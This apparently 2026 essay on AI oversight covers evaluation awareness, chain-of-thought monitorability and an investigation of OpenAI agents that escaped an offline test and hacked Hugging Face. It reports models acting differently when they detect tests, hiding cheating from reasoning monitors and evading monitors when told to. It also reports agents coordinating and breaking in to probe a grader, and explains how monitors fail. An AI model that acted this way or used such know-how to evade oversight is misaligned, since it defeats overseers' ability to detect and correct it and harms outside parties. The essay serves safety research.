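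The rule can also undercount awareness. In a simulation where Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model mentioned it. The responses were thousands of words long, so a sample of 50 random positions could easily miss the few where the model discussed the test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare tests or conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

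They could not check that belief directly, so they changed things that ought to affect it. Rewriting test questions to look more like real requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven tests they tried. Adding an internal signal associated with testing raised the measure, and subtracting the signal lowered it.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use, but they do not accept that these checks show the state is a belief about being tested. A state that represented artificial wording or a benchmark's format would probably respond in the same way. The distinction may not matter much to an overseer, though. If a model behaves better whenever a prompt looks artificial, its test results are misleading even if it has no concept of a test.

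### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described a general form of this difficulty years before anyone built an NLA. The paper's example is a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond while the camera still showed it in place. The AI must in some sense know about the tampering, since it can predict the false picture.

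People would like to train a reporter, an added component that uses the AI's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where they know the answer, and Christiano and colleagues point out that at least two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. A "direct translator" puts what the AI knows into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person who watched the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

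| What happens | What a viewer believes | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | It is there | No | Yes |

Trainers can label only the first two rows correctly, and the reporters give the same answers there, so they get the same score. If people sometimes mislabel a case, the human simulator even scores higher, because it reproduces their mistakes. Christiano and colleagues want a method that would work even in the worst case, and the tie shows that this method might not. They don't claim that training would produce the human simulator.

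Rewarding reporters whose answers depend heavily on the AI's internal state may not rule out human simulators, even though a human simulator needs little more than the video. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the internal state only as a source of random numbers for choosing among stories that a viewer would find plausible. Its answers would change whenever the internal state changed, but they would still tell people nothing they couldn't have guessed.

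NLAs don't learn from people's answers in this way, but they could fail in a similar way. A verbalizer might describe what an intelligent reader of the text would expect the model to be thinking. Its preliminary training encourages this, because it is trained on Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking. Anyone who read the blackmail scenario might suspect a test, and would suspect it less if the scenario were rewritten to be more realistic. So comparing tests with real use, or original questions with realistic ones, can't easily show whether the model recognises a test or the text merely looks like one.

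Checks are most informative when the true explanation differs from what a reader would guess. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker well before anything in the prompt indicated this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then searched the training data and found prompts that somebody had translated into English without translating the answers. A verbalizer that only summarised the prompt would probably not have mentioned Russian so early.

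The researchers also tested whether editing a description had the predicted effect. In the couplet's description, they replaced the rabbit with a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model. The couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another experiment, hidden instructions rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference, the model gave more odd numbers. These experiments show that some of a description's content influences behaviour, but Šekrst and Geld note that the result would look much the same whether the edited state was a belief or just a representation of the instructions.

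The model from Anthropic's 2025 game has a known hidden objective, so auditors' findings can be checked against it. According to Anthropic, AI auditors with an NLA but no access to training data found the objective 12% to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for auditors without an NLA. This is better evidence that internals alone can reveal an objective than the earlier games gave. But most attempts failed, and NLAs trained on a later layer did not mention reward models at all. An auditor of a real model wouldn't know in advance which layer to read.

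### What changed when researchers suppressed the recognition

Researchers can also alter a model's recognition that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 by steering, which means adding or subtracting a chosen pattern of activations while the model runs. Its researchers recorded the model's activations on pairs of prompts, such as one describing an AI "undergoing testing" and one describing an AI having a conversation. They then subtracted a small multiple of the difference at every layer. As a control, they did the same with patterns unrelated to testing, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving.

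Subtracting one of the four test-related patterns, the difference between testing and conversation, moderately increased misaligned behaviour in the automated audits, mainly because the model became more willing to help users with harmful requests and to follow harmful instructions from the company deploying it. Subtracting the other three had much smaller effects. In separate tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing people for crimes, misbehaviour stayed near zero.

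Anthropic steered an early version of Mythos Preview using three patterns, related to being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when unobserved. Subtracting any of them moderately increased misaligned behaviour, especially help with misuse, but the rate stayed below that of Opus 4.6 without steering. Deception rose slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it.

So the audits probably make both models look somewhat safer than they are, at least on misuse. But Anthropic offers another explanation for Opus 4.6. Suspecting a test may be part of how the model notices attempts to misuse it. If so, suppressing that suspicion would make the model easier to fool than it ever is with real customers, and the steered results would overstate the danger.

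The near-zero results for blackmail aren't conclusive either. Steering almost eliminated spoken awareness in that test. Using an activation oracle, a related tool that answers questions about a model's activations, the researchers found that unspoken awareness had fallen substantially but was still fairly common. The model may have behaved well partly because it still recognised the test. Someone who read only its words would have thought that steering had removed almost all of this awareness.

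Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI instead changed the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) summarises the results. When the researchers removed reasoning about being evaluated, the rate of covert actions, which the model hides from the people it works for, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

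Removing o3's written recognition that it was being tested raised its rate of covert actions by 11 percentage points, and inserting such recognition lowered it by about 6 points. Relative to their separate starting rates, these were a rise of about 83% and a fall of roughly a quarter. Together, the results make it likely that the written recognition itself affected what o3 did, although deleting a passage can also remove other considerations. Even with the inserted reasoning, o3 acted covertly in nearly a fifth of cases, so thinking about a test didn't reliably prevent covert actions. Editing the text also leaves any unspoken recognition in place. If that recognition also restrained o3, its rate of covert actions in situations it took to be real could be higher than 24%.

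### Who could check the finding

Mythos Preview usually didn't say so when it recognised a test, but overseers found out anyway. Their evidence doesn't depend on what the model says, although an NLA's output resembles self-report because a copy of the model writes the description. Training rewards the copy for helping to rebuild an activation, not for making the model look good. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the copy may therefore give an honest description even of a model that would lie if asked, but they didn't test this on a model that was strategically hiding its awareness.

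Outsiders still had to rely on the developer almost as much as before. Anthropic trained the verbalizer, chose the layer and the positions to read, removed some of the transcripts and decided what counted as awareness. The results it published weaken its own evidence that the model is safe, so it is less likely to have slanted them in its favour. But outsiders would not have known about the 6.5% if Anthropic had left it out, because the activations of Mythos Preview aren't public. Researchers elsewhere can test the method, since Anthropic released the training code, along with finished NLAs for several open models.

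In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic described "concerning hints" related to evaluation awareness. For Mythos 5, it reported significant rates of evaluation awareness, which the model did not always put into words. Anthropic's changing methods limit how well readers can follow the trend across these cards.

In May 2026 Apollo Research, writing with the auditing institute AVERI, argued that outside evaluators need the same access as a company's own staff. An evaluator with only black-box access can't tell whether a model behaved well because it recognised the test. Apollo asks for the model's unedited chain of thought, its activations, permission to train it further, and versions with fewer safeguards. It also argues that if a company can suppress evaluation awareness by steering, outside evaluators should be able to as well. To refuse outsiders any access that its own evaluators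 had used, a company would have to show that the outsiders didn't need it or could test just as well another way. For security, Apollo proposes isolated environments, similar to the compromise that Casper and colleagues described.

Apollo's business is testing models, and it would benefit from better access, but the o3 experiment supports its main point because the experiment required editing the model's reasoning. Apollo goes further than the evidence when it claims that evaluators must assume that awareness of being tested materially affects every black-box test, since suppressing that awareness made no measurable difference in several of Anthropic's tests.

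Equal access would also leave an outsider dependent on some of the developer's choices. If the company supplied a switch to suppress awareness of being tested, she would have to trust that it worked or use the activations to check. A rule that entitles outsiders only to the methods a company uses itself also gives the company a reason to use fewer of them, since a developer that never looked for unspoken awareness would have nothing to share. Apollo's list of minimum access partly solves this, because it would give evaluators the activations even if the company had never examined them.

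## Reading the chain of thought

A chain of thought looks more like a self-report than activations do because the model writes it in ordinary words, but the writing can also be part of how the model reaches its answer. Someone who multiplies 347 by 286 on paper needs the rows of figures to reach the answer, and anyone who reads them can see how she did it. If she adds a note saying she checked the result twice, the note is a report and could be false. A chain of thought can contain both kinds of writing, and a reader can't always tell them apart.

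### When a model has to write its steps down

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it runs the text so far through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in a row before it has to write something. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad. The model does part of the problem, writes down an intermediate result, and uses it as input for the next part.

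Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, built a case for oversight on this limit. About forty researchers signed the paper, many of them from rival AI companies. The argument runs as follows:

1. Without writing anything, a model can do only a limited number of steps in sequence.
2. Some tasks need more steps than that, probably including many of the plans that overseers worry about most.
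3. On those tasks, the model has to pass its intermediate results through the text.
4. Models learned to write from human language, so people can mostly read that text.
5. A reader therefore has a chance to see a complicated misdeed while the model is still planning it.

On easier tasks the model doesn't need a chain of thought, but it often writes its reasoning down anyway. Different training could remove this tendency. Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor this reasoning fragile for this reason, and accept that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, as with every other known method of oversight. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) credits earlier experiments by Emmons and colleagues with showing that the chain of thought becomes a necessary part of the computation on sufficiently difficult tasks.

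The need to write things down helps an overseer less than it may seem to, because it applies to the steps of a plan and not to the motive. An agent might need several paragraphs to work out how to disguise a change to some software, but it can decide to disguise it in a single step. The first three steps of the argument also don't guarantee that the text will be in readable English. A model could pass results to itself in a private shorthand, and current models write readably mainly because nobody has given them much reason to write differently.

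### Hints that models use without mentioning them

To learn what models omit, researchers plant an influence and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt. The hint might be a remark that a professor favoured one of the options, or an answer the model wasn't supposed to have seen. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a faithful account would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, in 39%.

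They also trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The models learned to choose the wrong answer more than 99% of the time. In five of the six settings, they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran a similar test and got a higher figure for DeepSeek-R1, which described the influence 59% of the time. A DeepSeek model that had not been trained to reason at length did so 7% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's measured faithfulness therefore depends on the hint, but training models to reason seems to have made them much more likely to describe what influenced them. Chua and Evans also found signs that training with reward models makes responses less faithful, which would make sense if reward models give higher scores to answers that sound principled.

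METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, replied to this research in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). Von Arx, Deng and colleagues pointed out that a model can follow a simple hint without any reasoning, so it doesn't need to write any down. When they made the hints complicated enough that a model had to work them out, the chain of thought nearly always showed it doing so. They also argued that a reader can often detect a hint's influence even when the model doesn't admit to it, much as a suspect's false alibi can be informative if it includes a detail that only somebody at the scene would know.

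Both findings matter to an overseer, but for different kinds of misconduct. She can expect to see a model work through a complicated fraud, but she shouldn't expect it to mention that it gave a customer worse advice because of a single sentence in its instructions.

The same weakness appears in a much newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model OpenAI had broadly released by September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that planted a patient's opinion in health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of it. Astra's chain of thought was less informative on this test than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and giving Astra more room to write didn't close the gap. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did.

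Researchers have also tested reasoning by editing it, as they did with o3. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments in which a team cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it.

### What happens when developers punish bad thoughts

Suppose a plant manager keeps a notebook in which he works out how to meet his production target, and the directors find a line in it about skipping a swab test to save time. If they check the swabs and discipline him for the missing one, he has a reason to stop skipping tests. If they never check the swabs and discipline him only for what he writes, he has a reason to leave skipped tests out of the notebook. He still plans the same way, but the notebook becomes another document he writes for the directors.

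OpenAI saw something similar when it trained a model on coding tasks that the model could pass by cheating. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) used a second model to read the chain of thought, and it caught cheating better than a monitor that saw only the model's actions. The cheating model often stated its plan outright. The researchers then penalised the model during training whenever the monitor found such a plan. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

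Training makes whatever earned a high score more likely. To avoid the penalty, the model could stop cheating and lose the reward for passing, or it could keep cheating and not mention it. Cheating silently scored higher, so training could produce it without the model deciding to hide anything.

Many developers therefore try not to grade the chain of thought. OpenAI said in a post shared in May by its president, Brockman (2026), that it avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It also disclosed that it had accidentally graded some chains of thought, and that this had affected released models. OpenAI's analysis found no sign that this had damaged monitorability, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed. Redwood is an outside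 research group, but OpenAI's staff contributed to the discussions behind the review, and outsiders could not have discovered the mistake from the finished models alone.

Keeping reasoning out of the grade doesn't remove all the pressure on it. The same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, so a model that learns to write careful, inoffensive answers may start to reason in the same style. Choosing which trained model to release has a weaker version of the same effect. A developer that threw away every model whose reasoning looked bad would tend to release one that was well behaved or that didn't write its bad reasoning down.

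### How researchers score monitorability

A test of faithfulness compares the stated reasons with the real ones. A test of monitorability is more practical, since it only checks whether a reader can work out what the model did. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, published in December 2025, introduced a set of tests that several later studies use. In each of them, a model does a task and a second model, the monitor, reads its chain of thought and answers a question about it. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes three types:

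- **Intervention tests** plant something in the prompt, such as a hint, and the monitor has to say whether it influenced the response.
- **Process tests** use problems with only a few known solutions, such as physics questions that require a particular theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- **Outcome-property tests** have the monitor predict something about the result, such as whether the model's code cheats.

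OpenAI's score combines two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases that the monitor catches, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of innocent cases that it clears:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

A monitor that caught 90% of cheating and cleared 40% of honest runs would score 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. One that flagged every run would catch all the cheating but score 0, and one that flagged runs by coin toss would score 0.25.

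Intervention tests need extra care because a model that received a hint might have got the question right without it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a formula that allows for this:

score = min(*m* / *r*, 1)

Here *m* is the share of successful runs that the monitor attributes to the hint, and *r* is the smallest share that the hint could have caused. Suppose a model succeeds 40% of the time without the hint and 80% with it. The hint then caused at least half of the successes in runs that included it, so *r* is 0.5. If the monitor attributes 30% of those successes to the hint, the score is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. A monitor that attributed every success to the hint would get a perfect 1, so researchers who use this formula have to check for false alarms separately.

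OpenAI's work in December 2025 was fairly reassuring. Monitors that read the reasoning could do much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers, and longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Two large training runs had not noticeably reduced monitorability on average. But on some tasks that the model could complete with less reasoning, its chain of thought got shorter during training and monitorability fell.

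Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI released most of the test data and the scoring code in April 2026, so outsiders can repeat the tests on any model whose reasoning they can see. They usually can't see the raw reasoning of the leading commercial models.

### GPT-6 Astra's shorter reasoning

OpenAI released Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Monitors did worse on Astra for most lengths of text, whether they read only the reasoning or both the reasoning and the actions.

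Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought and more often leaving them empty or nearly empty. This can lower an average even if chains of thought of the same length are just as revealing. Suppose a monitor catches misconduct in 90% of long chains of thought and 50% of short ones. If a model reasons at length 80% of the time, the monitor catches (0.8 × 90%) + (0.2 × 50%) = 82%. If its successor does so only 30% of the time, the monitor catches (0.3 × 90%) + (0.7 × 50%) = 62%.

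When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, much of the gap between Astra and Sol disappeared, though not in every test. Some of the remaining gap came from wording. In one coding test where both models got around a rule, Sol tended to describe this openly as bypassing the constraint, while Astra often described it as ordinary code tidying. OpenAI doesn't consider this proof of deliberate concealment. It could equally be a kind of rationalising, and a monitor would have trouble with it either way.

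Monitors that saw only actions and answers did better on Astra than on Sol. In one test, this was only because Astra hid its misconduct more clumsily, but in others its final answers were more open.

These results come from tests where nobody tried to make Astra evasive. OpenAI also ran tests in which it told Astra to avoid detection, and Astra sometimes evaded its monitors. Monitors that could also see Astra's actions were generally much harder to evade than those that saw only its reasoning, but they sometimes failed too. In one set of tests, just telling Astra that a monitor would read its chain of thought made it write less.

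Astra did not appear able to disguise complicated reasoning. When OpenAI gave it secret tasks that it could solve only by reasoning in text, a monitor that could see its reasoning and actions always detected them. This is good evidence for Korbak and colleagues' central argument, because the monitor could catch the model when it had to write out its reasoning. But Astra needs to reason in text much less often than earlier models did.

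### Control over reasoning, and reasoning without text

A model could more easily evade someone reading its chain of thought if it could control what it writes there while still solving the problem, or if it could solve the problem without writing out its reasoning. Researchers can measure both abilities without waiting for a model to misbehave.

To measure how well a model can control its chain of thought, researchers give it a problem and an unrelated instruction about its reasoning, such as to avoid the word "chromosome" while working through a genetics question. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, reported that models were bad at this. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, most succeeded less than 10% of the time, though they did far better when the instruction applied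 to their final answers. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it, noticed its mistake, and then used it four more times. Reinforcement learning also seemed to help overseers, since it reduced this kind of control more than tenfold in the models the researchers followed through training.

Astra reversed both results within six months. It followed such instructions far more often than Sol, and its control increased during reinforcement learning. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model separately and also found large increases:

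| Measure | Who measured it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of thought that followed the instruction (750 to 1,250 tokens long) | OpenAI | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Chains of thought that followed the instruction (the institute's own test) | UK AI Security Institute | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem solved half the time with no written reasoning | UK AI Security Institute | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

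In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra's chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk, as instructed, and the model still answered a history question correctly. The question presumably needed little reasoning. Astra had less control over its chain of thought when the reasoning was longer, which was also true of earlier models.

A model that can control its reasoning won't necessarily use that control to deceive anyone. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared 12 models and found that the relationship between control and monitorability varied with the type of instruction and test. Inc. Russia reports that in some trials of a later OpenAI study, the models with more control were no better at evading monitors.

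The last row of the table may matter more. Its times are task lengths, so Astra could do half an hour's worth of competition mathematics without writing anything down, more than eight times as much as Sol. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks and independently estimated the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier used data up to April 2026 to make a median prediction that models could exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

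Overseers who rely on a model's need to write out its reasoning have to keep checking which harmful plans it could form without writing. A plan that takes a skilled person days probably still requires text, but a decision to do slightly worse on a test or to leave a known flaw in some code might not. METR's complicated hints also need to be rechecked, since a newer model may be able to work out in one step what earlier models had to write down.

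OpenAI defends the release by saying that Astra behaved better than Sol in its alignment tests, and that good behaviour matters more than monitoring. That priority is reasonable, but OpenAI concedes in a revision to the system card that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should consider this absence alongside the limits of monitoring. If Astra had misbehaved in a way that left little trace in its actions, OpenAI's monitors would have been less likely to detect it than if Sol had done the same.

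### Recurrent depth

Shortly before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had built Astra with a technique called recurrent depth. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, explains that such a model passes its activations through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything. Studies have found that these models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

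Suppose a model has 100 layers and runs 50 of them four times each and the rest once. It then does 250 layers' worth of computation for every token, so it can do more reasoning before it has to write any down. This weakens the first step in Korbak and colleagues' argument.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Kahn's article describes looped models as producing no text except the final answer. That can't be right for Astra, since OpenAI and outside testers have read its chains of thought. Raschka points out that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning. It adds hidden computation before each token, as making the model bigger would. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* likewise describes a model that repeats its computation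 and then writes a token as usual.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible, and promised more details later. Several critics worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because competitors could repeat the loops many more times, until their models needed little text. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

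In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. That leaves open whether those changes explain how much Astra can do without reasoning in text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, found that some architectural changes improve what models can do without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase their control over their reasoning. How much the loops contributed to Astra's results remains unclear to outsiders.

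An unusual architecture doesn't always make a model harder to read. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) tested a model that refines many words at once instead of writing them in order. That model was about as monitorable as Google's ordinary Gemma model, even though its chains of thought were shorter.

### Better models may need to write less anyway

The November study also found a cause that developers will find harder to give up. Models could do more without written reasoning if their base model (the model before any training to reason or to chat) had lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then:

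perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gave two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of √16 = 4 on them, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely options each time. Developers spend a lot of money to lower this number because a model that predicts text better is generally more capable.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link and calls on all the leading companies to publish their own figures. If it holds, a ban on looped architectures would only slow the decline. OpenAI itself concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent, though it calls both of its measures imperfect proxies. Neither of them measures how legible the text is to a person.

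Developers can keep more of the reasoning in text by using more computing power. OpenAI's earlier research found that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one with a short chain. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power for the same result. This would noticeably raise expenses for a company that answers millions of requests a day, and the main effect on its customers would be slower answers.

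Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. They measure this with mutual information:

*I*(*C*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*)

*H*(*Y*) is a reader's uncertainty about the output *Y* before seeing the chain of thought *C*, and *H*(*Y* | *C*) is the uncertainty left after reading it. If half of a model's answers were unsafe and its reasoning always revealed which, a reader would gain one bit of information about safety, but nothing if the model wrote the same paragraph every time. The method uses no monitor that the model could learn to fool. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning other training had degraded, including one that had learned to evade a monitor.

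This is promising, but reasoning can predict an output without explaining it. The manager might accurately write in his notebook that he will skip Thursday's swab, but give a false reason. The notebook would then help a director predict what he will do more than understand why.

### Who gets to read the text

A developer decides whether outsiders see the raw chain of thought, a summary or nothing. Companies have a commercial reason to withhold the raw version, since competitors can train their own models on it. An outsider who sees only a summary has to trust the developer's choice of summarizer.

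The evaluations of Astra show how much access to the chain of thought varies. The UK institute could read the raw reasoning and found it generally understandable but compressed, with more unclear phrases than in earlier models. It also had preliminary evidence that the text becomes less legible later in long tasks. When the institute tried the summaries that ordinary users receive, up to 80% of them were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. Apollo Research had three days with Astra and could see its chain of thought for two of them. Because OpenAI had not given Apollo access to Sol's reasoning, Apollo compared Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5 instead of Sol's.

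TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that Pachocki and Ryan Greenblatt, one of the most prominent critics of Astra's design, both signed the 2025 position paper. The position paper called on developers to measure monitorability, publish the results in their system cards and weigh them when deciding whether to train or release a model. OpenAI did publish unfavourable results, and the UK institute independently confirmed the rise in the two underlying abilities. But the institute did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors, so the public has only OpenAI's account of that.

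OpenAI has promised not to let monitoring weaken further beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well outside their training. It lists activation monitoring and confessions among the possible replacements. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the same paper, wants an industry-wide standard with technical specifications, because a limit one company sets for itself doesn't bind the others.

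## The outside investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

Outsiders rarely get to read the raw reasoning of a leading company's models. In the summer of 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI showed three outsiders more than a thousand transcripts of such reasoning.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI intended them to work alone and offline. From 8 July, many of them used an internal service for installing software to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. They found login credentials exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. According to its technical report on the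 incident, OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

### What the investigators had to work with

For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They relied mainly on a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the team free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

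Wijk and colleagues don't describe examining activations, and OpenAI lists the material it reviewed as chains of thought, actions and final outputs. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the attack, so the investigators couldn't question it or replay its runs with one fact changed. They couldn't test, for example, whether an agent running on it would still have joined the attack if no other agent had. Only OpenAI, which has the weights, could run the saved transcripts through the model again and record its activations. The investigation therefore tested how much outsiders can learn from a model's reasoning and actions without access to its internals.

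### A grader that did not exist

About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Once it was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined in.

The agents began looking for ways to cheat when they got stuck on tasks that nobody could solve. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30–40% of the target programs, the specified flaw can't lead to the flag. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task.

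But the agents thought the flag alone was of little use. They had concluded from the benchmark's published paper that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got its flag the wrong way. OpenAI had set up no such check, so an agent could have passed just by submitting the flag. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the nonexistent grader. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked.

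An AI analyst sorted the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts, so at least 86 wanted both. It judged the grader to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI instead says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions. To prevent a repeat, a developer could keep solutions out of reach. This would remove much of the temptation if agents mainly want solutions, but it won't help if they mainly want to know how their work will be checked.

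The agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but showed almost no interest in falsifying their reasoning, although a grader with the full transcript would have seen both. The investigators searched every transcript for agents planning to manipulate their chain of thought to fool the grader and found none. They aren't sure why, but one of their guesses is that the agents may have learned not to worry about a grader reading their chains of thought because OpenAI tries not to train on them. If so, this policy helped the investigators a great deal, because agents wrote quite openly about faking the rest of the record.

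The reasoning also contained information that a log of actions would not. Agents often wrote that hacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One justified continuing by writing "task impossible, peers doing it", while another decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. In all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases where an agent considered alerting a human, and none did. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it.

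The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but rarely about hiding from people. That is only mildly reassuring, because a decision to deceive someone may take too little reasoning to show up in the text, and a few of these agents gave malicious changes harmless-sounding names.

### Three visits, three pictures

The investigators had planned to stay for two days. They started on the evening of 29 July with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial copy of the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts. They received the full board late on the last day. In their first draft they wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, because they didn't know how complete the material was.

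OpenAI had chosen these transcripts largely by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face. Such a selection will contain plenty of hacking, but it may leave out the agents that organised the work or talked others into it. On their second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators measured how much was missing by taking 15 messages about the attack from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Only three came from agents they could find in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

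Before that visit, the investigators had told OpenAI that it could either supply a much broader set of data or have them publish sooner and state clearly what was missing. OpenAI chose earlier publication because assembling the data would take substantial time. After the 30% result, it collected a larger set anyway and invited them back.

For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. OpenAI had selected them with a simple search for agents that had used the main board. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and traced 99 to an agent in their collection, and 93 of those to the exact action that posted the message.

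An accountant can use the same kind of check to test whether a ledger is complete, by picking deliveries from the warehouse's records and looking for each one in the ledger. Here the board corresponds to the warehouse's records and the transcripts to the ledger. OpenAI supplied both the board and the transcripts, so the check would miss anything absent from both, but the investigators no longer had to take the company's word that the transcripts were nearly complete. The check found one miss in 100, so the true gap could still be around 5%. Individual transcripts also had holes, so the investigators estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

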